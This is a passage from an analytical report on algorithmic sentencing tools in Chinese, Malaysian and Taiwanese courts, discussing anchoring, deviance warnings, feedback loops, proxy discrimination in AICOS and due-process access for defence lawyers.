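In plea cases, though, this would not be enough to protect the judge's independence. If the prosecutor has followed the 206 system's prediction, the judge receives it as the prosecutor's recommendation and can be anchored by it without ever opening the system. The prosecutor would therefore also have to form an opinion before seeing the prediction, and the judge would have to choose a provisional sentence before reading the recommendation.

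### Who answers for a mistake, and who can find it

Wu and Lin also found that the system gives officials a way to avoid responsibility. If the man in the fight serves too long because the calculation left out his role as an accessory, the prosecutor can blame the software. The developers can reply that the file was unclear or that a person should have checked the result. The judge can point out that the prosecutor agreed with the system's prediction.

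The Supreme People's Court's 2022 opinions on AI place final responsibility on the person who decides the case. Judges may still have an incentive to follow the system, because they can defend a recommended sentence as normal, while a departure that turns out to be wrong is visibly their own choice. Requiring reasons only from those who disagree would strengthen that incentive. A better rule would also ask those who accept the recommendation to explain why it fits the case.

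Defence lawyers would be the most likely to find a mistake, because their clients would benefit. But Wu and Lin report that these lawyers have no access to the 206 system, cannot challenge its algorithms, and often do not know that anyone has used it. The companies that supply the technology protect it as a trade secret. Guo and Yang add that this lack of access weakens the defence in plea talks, where both sides are supposed to have some bargaining power. China's defence lawyers were already at a disadvantage before prosecutors had the tool.

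Most lawyers would learn more from a list of the facts the system used, the similar cases it found and the range it produced than from its source code. The lawyer in the fight case could see immediately that "accessory" was missing and, with access to the system, could add it and get a new range.

Wu and Lin recommend giving the defence access to such tools. Guo and Yang go further and propose digital rights for defendants, including the right to use the system, have its results explained and get professional help. Professional help matters because a defendant without a lawyer would gain little from a list of 50 variables. These proposals would only partly solve the trade-secret problem, since someone who can test the system may still need to know why employment history changes the result.

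### Jiangsu: a warning when the judge differs

Jiangsu's High People's Court has a platform that compares the judge's sentence with a predicted one. Its five modules recommend similar cases, supply legal references, assist with sentencing, correct errors and warn of unusual sentences. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, the platform takes its information automatically from the case file. It then calculates a "deviance ratio" between the predicted sentence and the judge's, and issues a warning if the ratio exceeds a fixed threshold.

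The exact formula is not public. A simple version would divide the difference by the prediction:

$$D = \frac{|y - \hat{y}|}{\hat{y}}$$

Here $y$ is the judge's sentence and $\hat{y}$ is the predicted sentence. The table shows what would happen with an invented threshold of 30 per cent.

| Predicted sentence | Judge's sentence | Deviance ratio | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 12 months | 20% | No |
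| 10 months | 14 months | 40% | Yes |
| 10 months | 6 months | 40% | Yes |
| 120 months | 150 months | 25% | No |

Because the measure is proportional, an extra thirty months on a long sentence does not trigger a warning. A court could add a second limit, set in months, for serious cases.

The Diplomat (2019) reported that some Chinese courts were trying out an "abnormal judgment warning", mainly to monitor criminal sentences. The warning goes automatically to the judge's superiors and prompts them to look into the judge's conduct. It can therefore affect the judge's career, whereas a warning seen only by the judge would just be a reminder to check the sentence.

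Guo and Yang report that the courts of Suzhou, also in Jiangsu, use a system that extracts the information from simple cases and drafts the judgment, which the judge only has to confirm. They consider this more efficient than Shanghai's approach but think it partly undermines the judge's autonomy.

Shanghai is now also adding warnings. A procurement notice for the city's "digital court" describes software that monitors cases from filing until after judgment for procedural mistakes and signs of corruption. According to a companion notice, the digital court began with supervision in 2023, and the next stage is to help judges while they work on a case.

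### Why warn judges at all

Warnings can catch a sentence that is badly out of line before the defendant has served it. They also make corruption harder. If a judge takes a bribe to cut a sentence from 36 months to 18, the deviance ratio is 50 per cent, and someone may ask why. Because the platform reads the case file directly, the judge can't avoid a warning just by entering false details. A corrupt judge could still cut the sentence to 26 months and stay under a 30 per cent threshold, but that is a smaller reduction to offer in return for a bribe.

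The best evidence for warnings comes from Beijing. *量刑自由裁量权的边界* (Wu Yuhao, 2021), a study of the limits of sentencing discretion, analysed nearly 50,000 judgments for theft, fraud, robbery, intentional injury and traffic offences. Most judges gave sentences close to the collective norm. Only a few departed from it significantly, and fewer still did so for several offences. A court could therefore concentrate its warnings on a small number of judges.

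This is a different method from Jiangsu's, and probably a fairer one, because it looks at a judge's record over many cases. Suppose a model's errors have a standard deviation of 5 months and are as likely to be too high as too low. If a judge is always 2 months too harsh, nobody could detect it from one case. But over 100 independent cases, the standard deviation of the average error falls to

$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{100}} = 0.5 \text{ months},$$

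so the 2 months would stand out clearly. A warning about a single sentence cannot average out the model's errors in this way. The comparison does require care, because a judge who gets the most serious robberies will look harsh if the model misses what makes them serious.

The benefit is also limited. Wu Yuhao found that the judge's identity explained 5 to 11 per cent of the differences in sentences. Much of the rest is legitimate, since some thefts are worse than others. But some may come from judges who, like those in the Second Circuit, are harsh in one case and lenient in the next. Warnings about individual cases might catch this inconsistency if the predictions were accurate enough.

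The predictions may not be accurate enough for a 30 per cent warning threshold. The best language model in the November 2026 test by Hu, Kong and colleagues was off by about a fifth on average, so that threshold would produce many warnings about ordinary sentences. Jiangsu's system may be more accurate because it can use the full case file and local cases, but there seems to be no published figure for its accuracy.

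### Judges who aim for the middle

The main objection is that judges will change their sentences to avoid warnings. A judge who thinks an unusual defendant deserves 6 months, but sees a prediction of 10, can avoid a warning by choosing 7, because the deviance ratio is then exactly 30 per cent and does not exceed the threshold. The sentence is then counted as consistent in the statistics.

Fan Chuanming's *被敞视的法官* examines how digital systems expose judges to their supervisors, and compares the result to a panopticon, a prison where the guards can watch any inmate at any time. Supervisors used to check a judge's work mainly before or after a decision, but now they can follow it throughout, and every step leaves a record. Fan accepts that this makes judges follow the rules more closely, but warns that it can lead to similar sentences in cases that call for different ones.

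The warning also does little to help a judge correct a mistake. In *论人工智能时代量刑规范化的实体进路*, a study of sentencing reform in the age of AI, Wang Yijue (2025) points out that such systems compare only the final sentences and can't explain what caused the difference. The judge may have started from a higher baseline, given less credit for a confession or considered something that the model left out. A system that compared the baseline and each adjustment separately would show where the judge and the model differed, and would be easier for the judge to respond to.

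Wang Yijue is more deeply concerned that predictions based on the average of past cases push judges towards past levels of punishment, whether or not those were right. After the 2011 riots in England, courts gave unusually harsh sentences to deter others. A model trained on those cases would go on recommending such sentences after the emergency ended. Judges in China also sentence more severely during periodic campaigns against particular crimes, which could have the same effect.

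### When the model learns from judges who followed it

This becomes a feedback loop if courts retrain the model on sentences that it has already influenced. Suppose judges on their own would give $m$ months for a certain theft, but the model predicts $p_n$. They move a fraction $w$ of the way towards the prediction, so they give $(1-w)m + wp_n$. If the next version of the model learns only from these sentences, its prediction is

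$$p_{n+1} = (1-w)m + wp_n, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p_{n+1} - m = w(p_n - m).$$

The error is multiplied by $w$ each time. Suppose judges would give 10 months and the first model wrongly predicts 14. If they move halfway towards the prediction, the error falls from 4 months to 2, and then to 1. If they move 90 per cent of the way, it falls only to 3.6 and then 3.2. If they adopt the prediction, the error stays at 4 and 14 months becomes the normal sentence.

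A court that checked the model against its recent sentences would also think it more accurate than it is. When judges move 90 per cent of the way to its prediction, they give 13.6 months, so the prediction appears to be wrong by only 0.4 months, even though it is 4 months away from what they would have given on their own. For the same reason, a rising acceptance rate in Shanghai could mean that the predictions have improved, or that judges have got used to following them.

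This is a simplified model. Real judges differ, and developers may mix old cases with new ones, which would also slow any change. But it shows why forming an opinion before seeing the prediction is useful beyond the individual case. Judges who think independently keep $w$ low, and their sentences can correct the next version of the system. A court could also withhold predictions in some cases and test the system only on those.

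Wang Yijue would go further and have the model start from an explicit view of what punishment is for, with each factor weighted to fit that view, rather than reproduce the average of past sentences. For now, Wang Yijue would use AI mainly for the part of the sentence that reflects the seriousness of the offence, and leave judges to assess how dangerous the offender is. Explicit weights would let people see and debate the choices behind the numbers, as the Zichuan approach did, but would also be open to Ji's objection that no set of rules covers every case.

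### Xiao Baogong and what outsiders can check

Prosecutors and judges also use a commercial product, the Xiao Baogong Intelligent Sentencing Prediction System, named after Bao Zheng, a Song dynasty official famous for his honesty. The Oxford Institute reports that it suggests penalties based on earlier judgments in similar cases, and that users are free to ignore its suggestions. The Institute separately lists "Little Judge Bao", a tool that a district prosecutors' office in Guangdong has used since 2022. The two are probably the same product, since "Little Judge Bao" is a translation of "Xiao Baogong".

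The user selects the place, the offence and the relevant circumstances from lists, and the program shows its calculation. In one published example, the baseline was 67 to 70 months. The guidelines allowed a reduction of up to 60 per cent for mitigating circumstances, and the program applied the full 60 per cent, which gave 27 to 28 months. A judge who applied half that reduction would have reached about 48 months. The program therefore made the most important discretionary choice in the case, but it showed the percentage and let the user change it.

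The company's tool was available online to anyone in 2022, including defendants and their lawyers, which makes it much easier to challenge than the 206 system. The company said the tool used only factors from official sentencing guidelines, and not sex or social status. A defence lawyer could use it to prepare for plea talks, although a different result would not prove that the prosecutor's system was wrong.

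Researchers have also published methods for detecting unusual sentences. *人工智能辅助法官决策研究*, a study of AI support for judges, developed one from 460,486 criminal judgments of 2018 covering 62 charges. Outsiders can examine these published methods, but Jiangsu's platform is harder to judge because the public doesn't know its threshold, how many warnings it has issued, how often judges changed a sentence after receiving one, or whether any warning has exposed corruption. Even if judges usually changed their sentences, someone would have to read the cases to find out whether the judge or the prediction had been wrong.

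## Malaysia: sentences recommended in open court

In Sabah and Sarawak, the two Malaysian states on Borneo, magistrates have shown the recommended sentence on a courtroom screen and let the defence respond before deciding. In Shanghai, defence lawyers often don't know that a prosecutor has used a prediction.

The system is usually called AICOS, short for AI in Court Sentencing. Sarawak Information Systems, a state government company, developed it with the judiciary. When the courts introduced it in February 2020, it covered drug possession under section 12(2) of the Dangerous Drugs Act and rape under section 376 of the Penal Code, according to The Star's *Sabah begins AI for data sentencing* (2020).

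The Sun described the first hearing, in Kota Kinabalu, the capital of Sabah. An unemployed 26-year-old man pleaded guilty to possessing 0.16 grams of methamphetamine. The maximum penalty was five years in prison and a fine of RM100,000 (about 24,000 US dollars at the time). His lawyer, Hamid Ismail, asked for a good behaviour bond, which would have kept him out of prison. The prosecutor wanted a prison term because the offence was rampant in Sabah.

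The magistrate, Jessica Ombou Kakayun, then opened AICOS and typed in the weight of the drug and the man's previous convictions, occupation, marital status and age. AICOS recommended nine months in prison, with an estimated probability of 52.56 per cent. She asked the man whether he still wanted to plead guilty and invited both lawyers to comment on the recommendation. Nobody changed position, and she sentenced him to nine months.

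The second question about the plea was deliberate. Ting's *Pilot use of AI in Sabah, Sarawak court sentencing* reports that Malaysia's Chief Justice had said a month earlier that defendants would be able to predict the outcome before deciding how to plead. But the published lists of inputs don't include the plea. If AICOS ignores the plea, the screen cannot show a defendant how much longer his sentence would be after a trial, which is what he most needs to know.

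### What 52.56 per cent might mean

AICOS bases its recommendations on cases that courts in Sabah and Sarawak decided between 2014 and 2019. For the law dissertation *Seeing Eye to AI*, Mohd Nizam (2021) interviewed members of the courts' AI committee, who said they had identified in advance the factors that lawyers plead most often. The model was confidential. This is disappointing because, according to The Sun's *AI apps to assists judges in giving out prison sentences*, David Wong, then the Chief Judge of Sabah and Sarawak, had promised at the launch to disclose the algorithm.

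Khong and Ho (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Malaysian Courts*, tried to work out what the system might consist of from the judgment in its second case, that of Denis Modili. They discuss two standard methods. Linear regression predicts a number by adding up weighted inputs, and logistic regression turns such a sum into a probability. The two could work together like this:

$$m = a + \sum_k b_k x_k, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}, \quad s = c + \sum_k d_k x_k$$

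The $x_k$ are the inputs, such as the weight of the drug, $m$ is the prison term in months, and $p$ is the probability of prison rather than a fine. The other letters are weights learned from past cases.

This fits the account by Foong (2021) in *Bread & Kaya 27*, a lawyer's review of the year's cases, that AICOS gives percentages for a fine and for imprisonment and recommends whichever is higher. If so, the figure of 52.56 per cent means that prison was slightly more likely than a fine (47.44 per cent), not that nine months had that probability of being the right sentence. A lawyer arguing against prison could have usefully told the court that similar defendants had avoided it almost half the time.

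When the two options are this close, one minor input can decide between them. A probability of 52.56 per cent corresponds to $s = 0.10$. Suppose that being unemployed adds 0.2 to $s$ (an invented weight). For the same man with a job, $s$ would be −0.10 and the probability of prison 47.6 per cent, so the recommendation would change from nine months in prison to a fine.

A regression with half a dozen inputs fits on one page, so if Khong and Ho have guessed correctly, the courts could publish every weight and a defence lawyer could check the calculation by hand. More complex models need not be secret either. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Assault Sentence Prediction in New Zealand* (2022) presents a model built from 302 court decisions and designed to be explainable.

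### The decided cases

The table shows the first hearing and three later decisions collected in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Malaysia* (2026). The final figure in the Denis case comes from Foong.

| Case | Offence | Recommendation | Sentence | After appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hearing (2020) | 0.16 g of methamphetamine | 9 months | 9 months | Not reported |
| Denis (2020) | 0.01 g of methamphetamine | 10 months | 12 months | 6 months |
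| Adrian Kheung Peng Yin (2021) | Voluntarily causing hurt | Fine of RM800 to RM1,000 | Fine of RM1,800 | Not reported |
| Sukerdi bin Damit (2025) | 0.07 g of methamphetamine | 10 months | 10 months | 10 months |

The three drug recommendations do not increase with the amount of drugs. Denis had a sixteenth as much as the first defendant, but AICOS recommended a sentence one month longer for him. His record may explain this, since he was already serving eight months for another drug offence, according to the New Straits Times' *Malaysian judiciary makes history, uses AI in sentencing* (2020). Nobody outside the project can confirm that explanation, because the recommendation comes without a breakdown.

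The magistrate gave Denis two months more than AICOS recommended, partly because drug cases were so common in the area, and said the sentence should send a clear message to offenders. She may have counted deterrence twice. The judges who decided the 2014–2019 cases worked in the same two states and had probably often heard the same argument, so their sentences, and the recommendation based on them, may already have reflected it.

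On appeal, the High Court halved the sentence to six months and gave no reasons. According to The Sun, the chair of Malaysia's Criminal Law Review Committee cited the magistrate's departure from the recommendation as proof that human judgment must prevail, speaking at the ASEAN Law Forum in 2025. The example is odd because the AI's recommendation of ten months was closer to the final sentence than the magistrate's twelve.

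### What an appeal court can review

A defendant can appeal against the magistrate's sentence but not against the recommendation. Sukerdi tried to challenge both by arguing that the ten months AICOS had recommended was excessive. The High Court in Sandakan ruled that the magistrate had applied the correct principles and considered everything relevant, so it had no reason to change the sentence. In the passage quoted by the Blavatnik School of Government, the court does not discuss whether ten months was a sensible recommendation.

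The appeal court should still be able to spot easily that the magistrate typed 0.7 grams instead of 0.07, if the trial court kept a record of the inputs. The appeal judges can also ask whether the defence had a chance to respond and whether the magistrate gave independent reasons. But they cannot see how much the defendant's age or job added to the recommended sentence, or which past cases influenced it most. Comparing the sentence with the usual one won't help much either, since a recommendation calculated from usual sentences will nearly always look normal.

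Without reasons, it is also hard to tell whether a magistrate who agreed with AICOS reached the same sentence independently. A magistrate who has seen the program recommend ten months can list the correct principles and find that they support ten months. An appeal court could detect this only if the magistrate had recorded a provisional sentence before opening the program.

The High Court's unexplained reduction in the Denis case creates a similar problem. Later magistrates needed to know whether the judge thought ten months was too long for 0.01 grams or reduced the sentence for a reason particular to Denis. Without that explanation, the decision gives them little help in deciding when to depart from AICOS.

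### How often judges followed it

The Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian policy think-tank, studied the pilot in 2020. BusinessLIVE's *Robojudges push alarm buttons in Malaysia* reports that the institute found judges followed the recommendation in a third of the cases, all of which involved drug possession or rape. Some judges gave lighter sentences because of mitigating factors, and others gave heavier ones because they thought the recommended sentence would not deter people enough.

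The Khazanah finding is early evidence, probably from few cases, since the courts had used AICOS for less than a year. It suggests that judges were not simply copying the system's recommendations. Mohd Nizam's interviewees said in 2021 that courts used AICOS in more than 90 per cent of cases. That is compatible with the Khazanah finding, because a magistrate who consults AICOS and then ignores its recommendation has still used it.

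The share of recommendations that judges follow is a poor measure of influence, though, because a magistrate who rejects a recommended sentence can still be anchored by it and move part of the way towards it. The low share also weakens the argument that AICOS makes sentences consistent. If judges depart from its recommendations in two cases out of three, sometimes upwards and sometimes downwards, their sentences could differ as much as before. The courts could check this by comparing the spread of sentences for similar drug offences before and after February 2020, but no such comparison seems to have been published.

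### Consistency and the constitution

The judiciary defends AICOS by saying that judges gave different sentences for similar offences and had too little time to study past sentences. Abang Iskandar, who succeeded Wong as Chief Judge, told Liew in *How courts in Sabah and Sarawak are sentencing* that the past decisions lawyers on both sides submit take at least an hour to read, while AICOS takes only a few minutes. He emphasised that judges can still reject its recommendation, which may miss what is unique about a case.

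Denis's lawyer, Hamid Ismail, objected that the court should consider only the material before it and that the recommendation might affect the magistrate's thinking. He relied on two articles of the Federal Constitution. Article 5(1) says no one may lose their life or liberty "save in accordance with law", and Ismail has pointed out that the criminal procedure code does not provide for AI. Article 8(1) guarantees equality before the law.

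The magistrate replied that a higher court would have to decide the constitutional question, and that AICOS was only a guideline. Wong similarly said that nobody would know whether the system was constitutional until someone tested it in court. According to SoyaCincau (2020), he added that it would be improper for serving judges to give an opinion. The High Court could have settled the question in Denis's appeal, but it reduced his sentence without addressing it. No reported decision seems to have settled it since.

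The argument from Article 5 is weaker than it first appears, because the statute lets the magistrate choose any term up to five years, and judges have always looked at past sentences when choosing. In a 2020 case about obscene posts on Twitter, which Foong also reviews, a Sessions Court judge compiled a table of nine earlier sentences and described past sentences as "merely historical statements of what has happened in the past". It is hard to see why the constitution would allow a judge to read such a table but not a computer's summary of it.

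However, the judge's table listed each case and what the offender had done. A lawyer could point out that one offender had sold obscene material for profit and the client had not. AICOS replaces the cases with a number, so the defence cannot show how they differ from the client's. Ismail's objection is therefore strongest as a complaint about due process, and the courts could answer much of it by showing the most similar past cases next to the recommendation.

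Ismail also worried that young, inexperienced magistrates might accept the AI's recommendation without question. "The AI acts like a senior judge," he told BusinessLIVE. Judges in Khazanah's study departed from the recommendation more often than they followed it, but that would not help a defendant whose magistrate deferred to it.

### Taking race out of the data

Sarawak Information Systems removed race from the algorithm to prevent bias. The Khazanah report called such measures valuable but said they did not make the system perfect. One reason is that other inputs can act as proxies for race. Mohd Nizam gives the example of a postcode, which can reveal a person's race where different groups live in different areas.

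Suppose courts have dealt with 100 defendants from group A and 100 from group B, all for the same offence. They gave everyone in group A eight months and everyone in group B ten. Having a job made no difference to the sentence, but 80 of the defendants in group B were unemployed, compared with 20 in group A. A model that can see employment but not race learns these averages:

| | Group A | Group B | Average sentence |
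|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed | 20 people, 8 months | 80 people, 10 months | 9.6 months |
| Employed | 80 people, 8 months | 20 people, 10 months | 8.4 months |

The model therefore recommends 9.6 months for anyone without a job and 8.4 months for anyone with one. The average recommendation is 8.64 months for group A and 9.36 for group B. Removing race reduces the gap between the groups from 2 months to 0.72 but creates a new unfairness. An unemployed defendant from group A now gets a recommendation of 9.6 months instead of 8, because the model uses unemployment as a proxy for group B.

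More inputs can make this worse. If occupation, nationality and marital status together correctly identified the group of 95 per cent of defendants in each group, the gap would be 1.62 months, almost as large as before. Nationality, an input to the Peninsular Malaysia version of AICOS, is especially likely to correlate with ethnicity.

The developers might do better by keeping race in the training data. In the example, the model would then attribute all of the two months to race and none to employment. If the program then gave every defendant the same average value for race, it would recommend nine months for everyone. This would not undo the effect of unequal policing on defendants' criminal records.

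### A job and a marriage

It would be doubtful whether occupation and marital status should affect a sentence even if they revealed nothing about race. But judges do have respectable reasons to consider them. A steady job can make reoffending less likely, and prison would end that job. A married defendant may support a family that has done nothing wrong.

The inputs are poor measures of these reasons. Denis had seven children, which matters more than his marital status when considering how prison would harm his family, but the published lists do not mention children. A single mother would count as unmarried. A lawyer can tell a magistrate that the defendant lost his job when a factory closed, but AICOS receives only his occupation.

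The way the developers chose the factors adds to the problem. Lawyers often mention a job or a marriage because it might help their client, but that doesn't show it should affect the sentence. If a model recommends shorter terms for employed defendants, people who couldn't find work get longer recommended terms for the same drug offence and are punished partly for being poor.

A magistrate can also count a trait twice. If the recommendation is already a month lower because the defendant has a job, the lawyer may still persuade the magistrate to take off another month for the same reason. The magistrate cannot avoid this without knowing what the recommendation already includes. The simplest solution would be to limit AICOS to the offence and the criminal record, and leave personal circumstances to the hearing.

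Liew lists two further inputs, gender and past acquittals. "Acquittals" is probably a mistake for "convictions", which other accounts mention. If acquittals were an input, that is much more serious than using marital status, because a court should not treat someone differently for a past acquittal.

### From Borneo to Kuala Lumpur

In July 2021 the Federal Court's registry announced that lower courts in Peninsular Malaysia would adopt AI sentencing guidelines in phases. Daud (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Malaysian Legal System*, reports that the rollout would start in Kuala Lumpur and the nearby city of Shah Alam on 23 July, with 20 common offences, including assault, theft and traffic violations. The Bar Council, which represents lawyers, complained that it had received no guidelines and that criminal lawyers had not had a chance to comment.

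The recommendations for the peninsula were based on past sentences in Sabah and Sarawak, which have less than a fifth of Malaysia's population. The courts seem to have used these cases mainly because the system had started there. The same Penal Code and Dangerous Drugs Act apply throughout the country, so a thief in Kuala Lumpur arguably should get the same sentence as one in Kota Kinabalu, but that doesn't explain why two states should set the national standard.

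Local conditions can also justify different sentences. A fine of RM1,000 is a lighter punishment in a city with higher wages, and magistrates may take into account that an offence has become common in their area, as the magistrate in the Denis case did. In the case of Adrian Kheung Peng Yin, a Kuala Lumpur magistrate imposed a fine of RM1,800, twice the midpoint of the recommended range. It is impossible to tell from one case whether Kuala Lumpur's fines are generally higher or this magistrate was unusually severe. The courts could have found out by running the system on a few hundred old cases from the city before using it on new defendants. If most of its errors had been in the same direction, they would have known it needed local data.

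Expanding from two offences to 20 probably also made the recommendations less reliable. Abang Iskandar said the courts chose the original two because they had so much data on them. The Khazanah report already described five years of cases as somewhat limited, and less common offences would have had fewer examples.

The expansion to the peninsula appears to have stalled. The Star's *Justice backed by AI* (2022) reported that the trials in Kuala Lumpur and Shah Alam ended that April and that plans for the peninsula were still "in the pipeline" in June. In December 2025 the Chief Justice, Wan Ahmad Farid Wan Salleh, said the judiciary was still exploring the tools' use there (Malay Mail, 2025). The University of Sydney's *Exploring AI in criminal justice* (2025) describes them as being gradually introduced in the peninsula, but the Chief Justice is in a better position to know. He confirmed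 that magistrates and Sessions Court judges in Sabah and Sarawak were using AI for sentencing and were not bound by its suggestions.

### Waiting for a law

As of July 2026, Malaysia had no rules specifically for AI in criminal proceedings and no mandatory training for the judges who use it, according to the Blavatnik School of Government. Codes of ethics require judges and magistrates to be independent and diligent, which implies that they should not simply adopt a recommendation. Lawyers have more specific guidance, since the Malaysian Bar told them in July 2025 not to use generative AI to predict the outcome of cases. By contrast, magistrates in two states can consult a prediction from AICOS before sending someone to prison, though AICOS is probably a simpler kind of program than generative AI.

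The government is preparing an Artificial Intelligence Governance Bill that would cover AI systems and the organisations that develop or deploy them, The Star's *AI ecosystem to get new legal framework* (2026) reported in July. The digital minister now expects to introduce the bill in early 2027, according to The Star's *Gobind* (2026). It would include stricter safety controls, testing and human oversight for high-risk systems.

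A requirement for human oversight alone would change little, because a magistrate already makes the final decision. Testing could matter more if it compared recommendations across ethnic groups and regions, and if defence lawyers could see the results. But the plans published by July did not mention criminal procedure, so it is unclear whether the Bill will treat AICOS as high-risk or apply to the courts.

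## Taiwan and South Korea: showing judges past sentences, and a plan for AI in sentencing

Judges in Taiwan can look up cases similar to the one they are hearing and see the full range of sentences other courts gave, whereas AICOS gives Malaysian magistrates a single recommended sentence.

Yi-Yi Lee, a Taiwanese criminal court judge, traces these tools to the White Rose protests of the early 2010s in *Digitalising Courts in Asia*, edited by de Souza and Wellhausen (2025). A court had sentenced a man to three years and two months for sexually assaulting a six-year-old girl, although the prosecutor had asked for seven years and ten months. The Judicial Yuan, which administers Taiwan's courts, promised more transparent and consistent sentences. Because it could not tell judges what sentences to impose without infringing their independence, it gave them information instead.

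### Counting similar cases

The first tool was a searchable database, which judges received in 2012 and the public in 2016. Experienced judges listed the factors that make two cases alike, and law graduates read the judgments and tagged those factors by hand. The user picks an offence and ticks the factors that apply. The screen then shows how many judgments match and how their sentences are distributed.

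One of Lee's examples is a search of drink-driving judgments from 2010 for motorcyclists who had 0.5 to 0.74 milligrams of alcohol per litre of breath and had harmed nobody. The search found 205 offenders.

| Sentence | Offenders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | 86 | 42.0% |
| Custody of less than about two months | 87 | 42.4% |
| Both | 1 | 0.5% |
| Longer prison term | 31 | 15.1% |

A program that named only the most likely outcome would have answered "short custody", because one more offender received that than a fine. A judge who saw only this answer might think a fine unusually mild, even though fines were almost as common. The distribution also shows that 31 people went to prison for longer, which should prompt the judge to ask what was different about them.

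Shao, Huang and Huang (2023), in *Prediction Model for Drunk Driving Sentencing*, took the other approach and trained a neural network to choose one of four sentence categories from the facts and criminal record in Taiwanese drink-driving judgments. It was right 73 per cent of the time. A court could show the judge the network's probability for each category instead of only its choice. That would look much like a distribution of past sentences, but the judge would have no list of cases behind the percentages.

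### When nothing matches

Judges soon noticed that when they entered every factor, the database often returned only a handful of cases or none. With three factors ticked, a search for people who had aided a fraud found 2,826 judgments. Adding a fourth, that the offender had acted because of financial difficulties, cut this to 246.

The average is unreliable when only a few cases match. If the sentences have a standard deviation of one month, the average of 100 cases is uncertain by about 0.1 months and the average of four cases by half a month. Leaving out a factor gives more matches, but the matched cases are less alike. Two judges who leave out different factors can also get different averages for the same defendant.

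The second tool, the Sentencing Trend System, avoids this by calculating a suggested sentence. The Judicial Yuan began developing it in 2014 and opened it to the public in 2018. A regression on past judgments estimates how much each factor lengthened or shortened the sentence. A group of judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, academics and civil society representatives then reviewed the estimates and adjusted those that seemed unreasonable. The system adds up the values of the factors the user ticks and shows a suggested sentence and a range.

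This method always produces a suggestion, even for a combination of facts that no court has ever sentenced. If the basic sentence is two months, and a high alcohol reading and an injury each add one month (invented values), the suggestion for a very drunk rider who injures someone is four months. That will be too low if judges punish the combination more heavily than the two factors added together. The screen doesn't show how many cases match, so a judge can't tell whether a suggestion is supported by thousands of similar cases or none.

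The group's adjustments let people correct a value that reflected a bad habit of the courts. But they also make the final suggestion a mix of what judges did and what the group thinks they should have done, which is a problem for anyone who only wants to know the usual sentence.

### Using AI to read the judgments

Reading and tagging by hand was expensive, and the Judicial Yuan stopped updating the first database in 2019. The third version, which judges received in February 2023, uses AI for the tagging. *AI與量刑*, an article on AI and sentencing by 盧 and 王, describes how their team labelled 1,240 judgments on sexual offences by hand to train the program. The AI's tags determine which past cases count as similar, and the platform then reports the average, range and distribution of the sentences in those cases, without the AI predicting a sentence. A wrong tag puts the wrong case into the count,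 but a person can find the mistake by reading that judgment.

The new version has two search tools. In one, the judge enters facts such as the alcohol reading and the type of vehicle. In the other, which covers firearms, sexual and drug offences, the judge enters opinions, for example that the defendant's attitude after the offence counts in his favour. This tool then finds courts that took the same view.

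A judge who believes a defendant's remorse is genuine can use the opinion search to see how much remorse usually affects the sentence, but the search can't show whether the judge is right about the defendant. In Lee's example, the sentences became lighter as the user entered more favourable opinions, so two judges who disagree about the same defendant can each find a distribution of past sentences that supports their view.

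### A motorcyclist's appeal

On 22 March 2024 a man in New Taipei drank in the morning and set off on his motorcycle at about 5.40 in the afternoon. Twenty minutes later he collided with another rider, who was injured. His breath contained 1.13 milligrams of alcohol per litre, more than four times the legal limit of 0.25. He confessed, and a judge sentenced him to four months in prison and a fine of NT$80,000 (about 2,500 US dollars). He appealed, arguing that courts punished similar cases less severely.

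Three judges of the New Taipei District Court checked this claim in an appeal judgment, *113年度交簡上字第74號* (2025). They entered five factors into the fact-based system: no earlier drink-driving record, an alcohol reading between 1.0 and 1.49, a motorcycle, an accident causing ordinary injury, and a confession. The average prison term was 3.6 months. Where courts had combined prison with a fine, the averages were 3.1 months and NT$23,000. The first judge had not explained why the sentence departed from these figures, so the panel reduced it to three months and removed the fine.

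Both courts set a rate of NT$1,000 for each day of prison the man might pay off instead of serving, so the sentences can be compared in money, counting 30 days to a month.

| | Prison | Fine | Total in money |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 4 months | NT$80,000 | NT$200,000 |
| Average, prison with a fine | 3.1 months | NT$23,000 | NT$116,000 |
| Average prison term | 3.6 months | – | NT$108,000 |
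| Appeal panel | 3 months | None | NT$90,000 |

The fine, which was more than two months of the man's pay, accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between the first sentence and the average for sentences combining prison with a fine. A tool that predicted only the prison term would not have shown that part of the gap.

The search also helps separate good reasons for a heavy sentence from weak ones. The first judge had stressed the high alcohol reading and the injury, but the panel had searched for cases with both, so all the matching offenders had them. To justify departing from the sentences in matching cases, a judge needs something those cases lack.

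The first judge did have one such reason, since the legislature had repeatedly raised the penalties for drink-driving. The panel's search covered judgments from 2012 to 2025, and the maximum prison term rose from two years to three in 2022, so older sentences may have pulled the average down. Searching only recent years would have been fairer but would have found fewer matches.

The panel also quoted only averages, although the system shows the whole distribution. Four months might have been a very common sentence even though the average was 3.6. The panel didn't state in its judgment how many cases matched, so a reader can't tell how reliable the averages were.

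### Whether judges may look, and who else can

The panel wrote that past sentences cannot set the standard for a new case, because each defendant's guilt is individual. It used them only to check whether a sentence was far too heavy or too light, and held that a court must explain a marked departure from them.

Taiwan's Supreme Court has been less receptive to these systems. Lee describes a case in which the High Court overturned a sentence because the district court had departed from the first two systems' figures without explanation. The Supreme Court upheld that result in 2019 but rejected the reasoning. It wanted judges to concentrate on the case in front of them and disregard irrelevant information from other cases, including the sentences these systems display. The High Court was relying on the principle of equality, which requires a judge to know how others have sentenced similar people,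 while the Supreme Court was relying on proportionality, which requires a punishment that fits the particular defendant.

The New Taipei panel's approach is a reasonable compromise, because judges can still depart from the average when they have a good reason. But as in Shanghai, requiring reasons only for departures encourages judges to stay close to the average.

Su Kai-ping, a law professor at National Taiwan University, argues that AI in sentencing may conflict with due process, equality and proportionate punishment in *人工智慧時代的司法韌性* (2026), an article on how courts can adapt to AI. In Su's view, courts would then be redefining constitutional principles as well as adopting a new tool.

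Access to these systems matters for due process. Anyone can use the first two. When Lee wrote, only judges could use the third, though she expected it to open later. If only judges could still use it in early 2025, the motorcyclist's lawyers could not have run the panel's search before the hearing. Lee argues that a system's output counts as evidence in the widest sense once a judgment refers to it, which raises the question of whether the defendant may see the method and the search terms. The New Taipei judgment lists its search terms, but the case was over by the time the judgment appeared.

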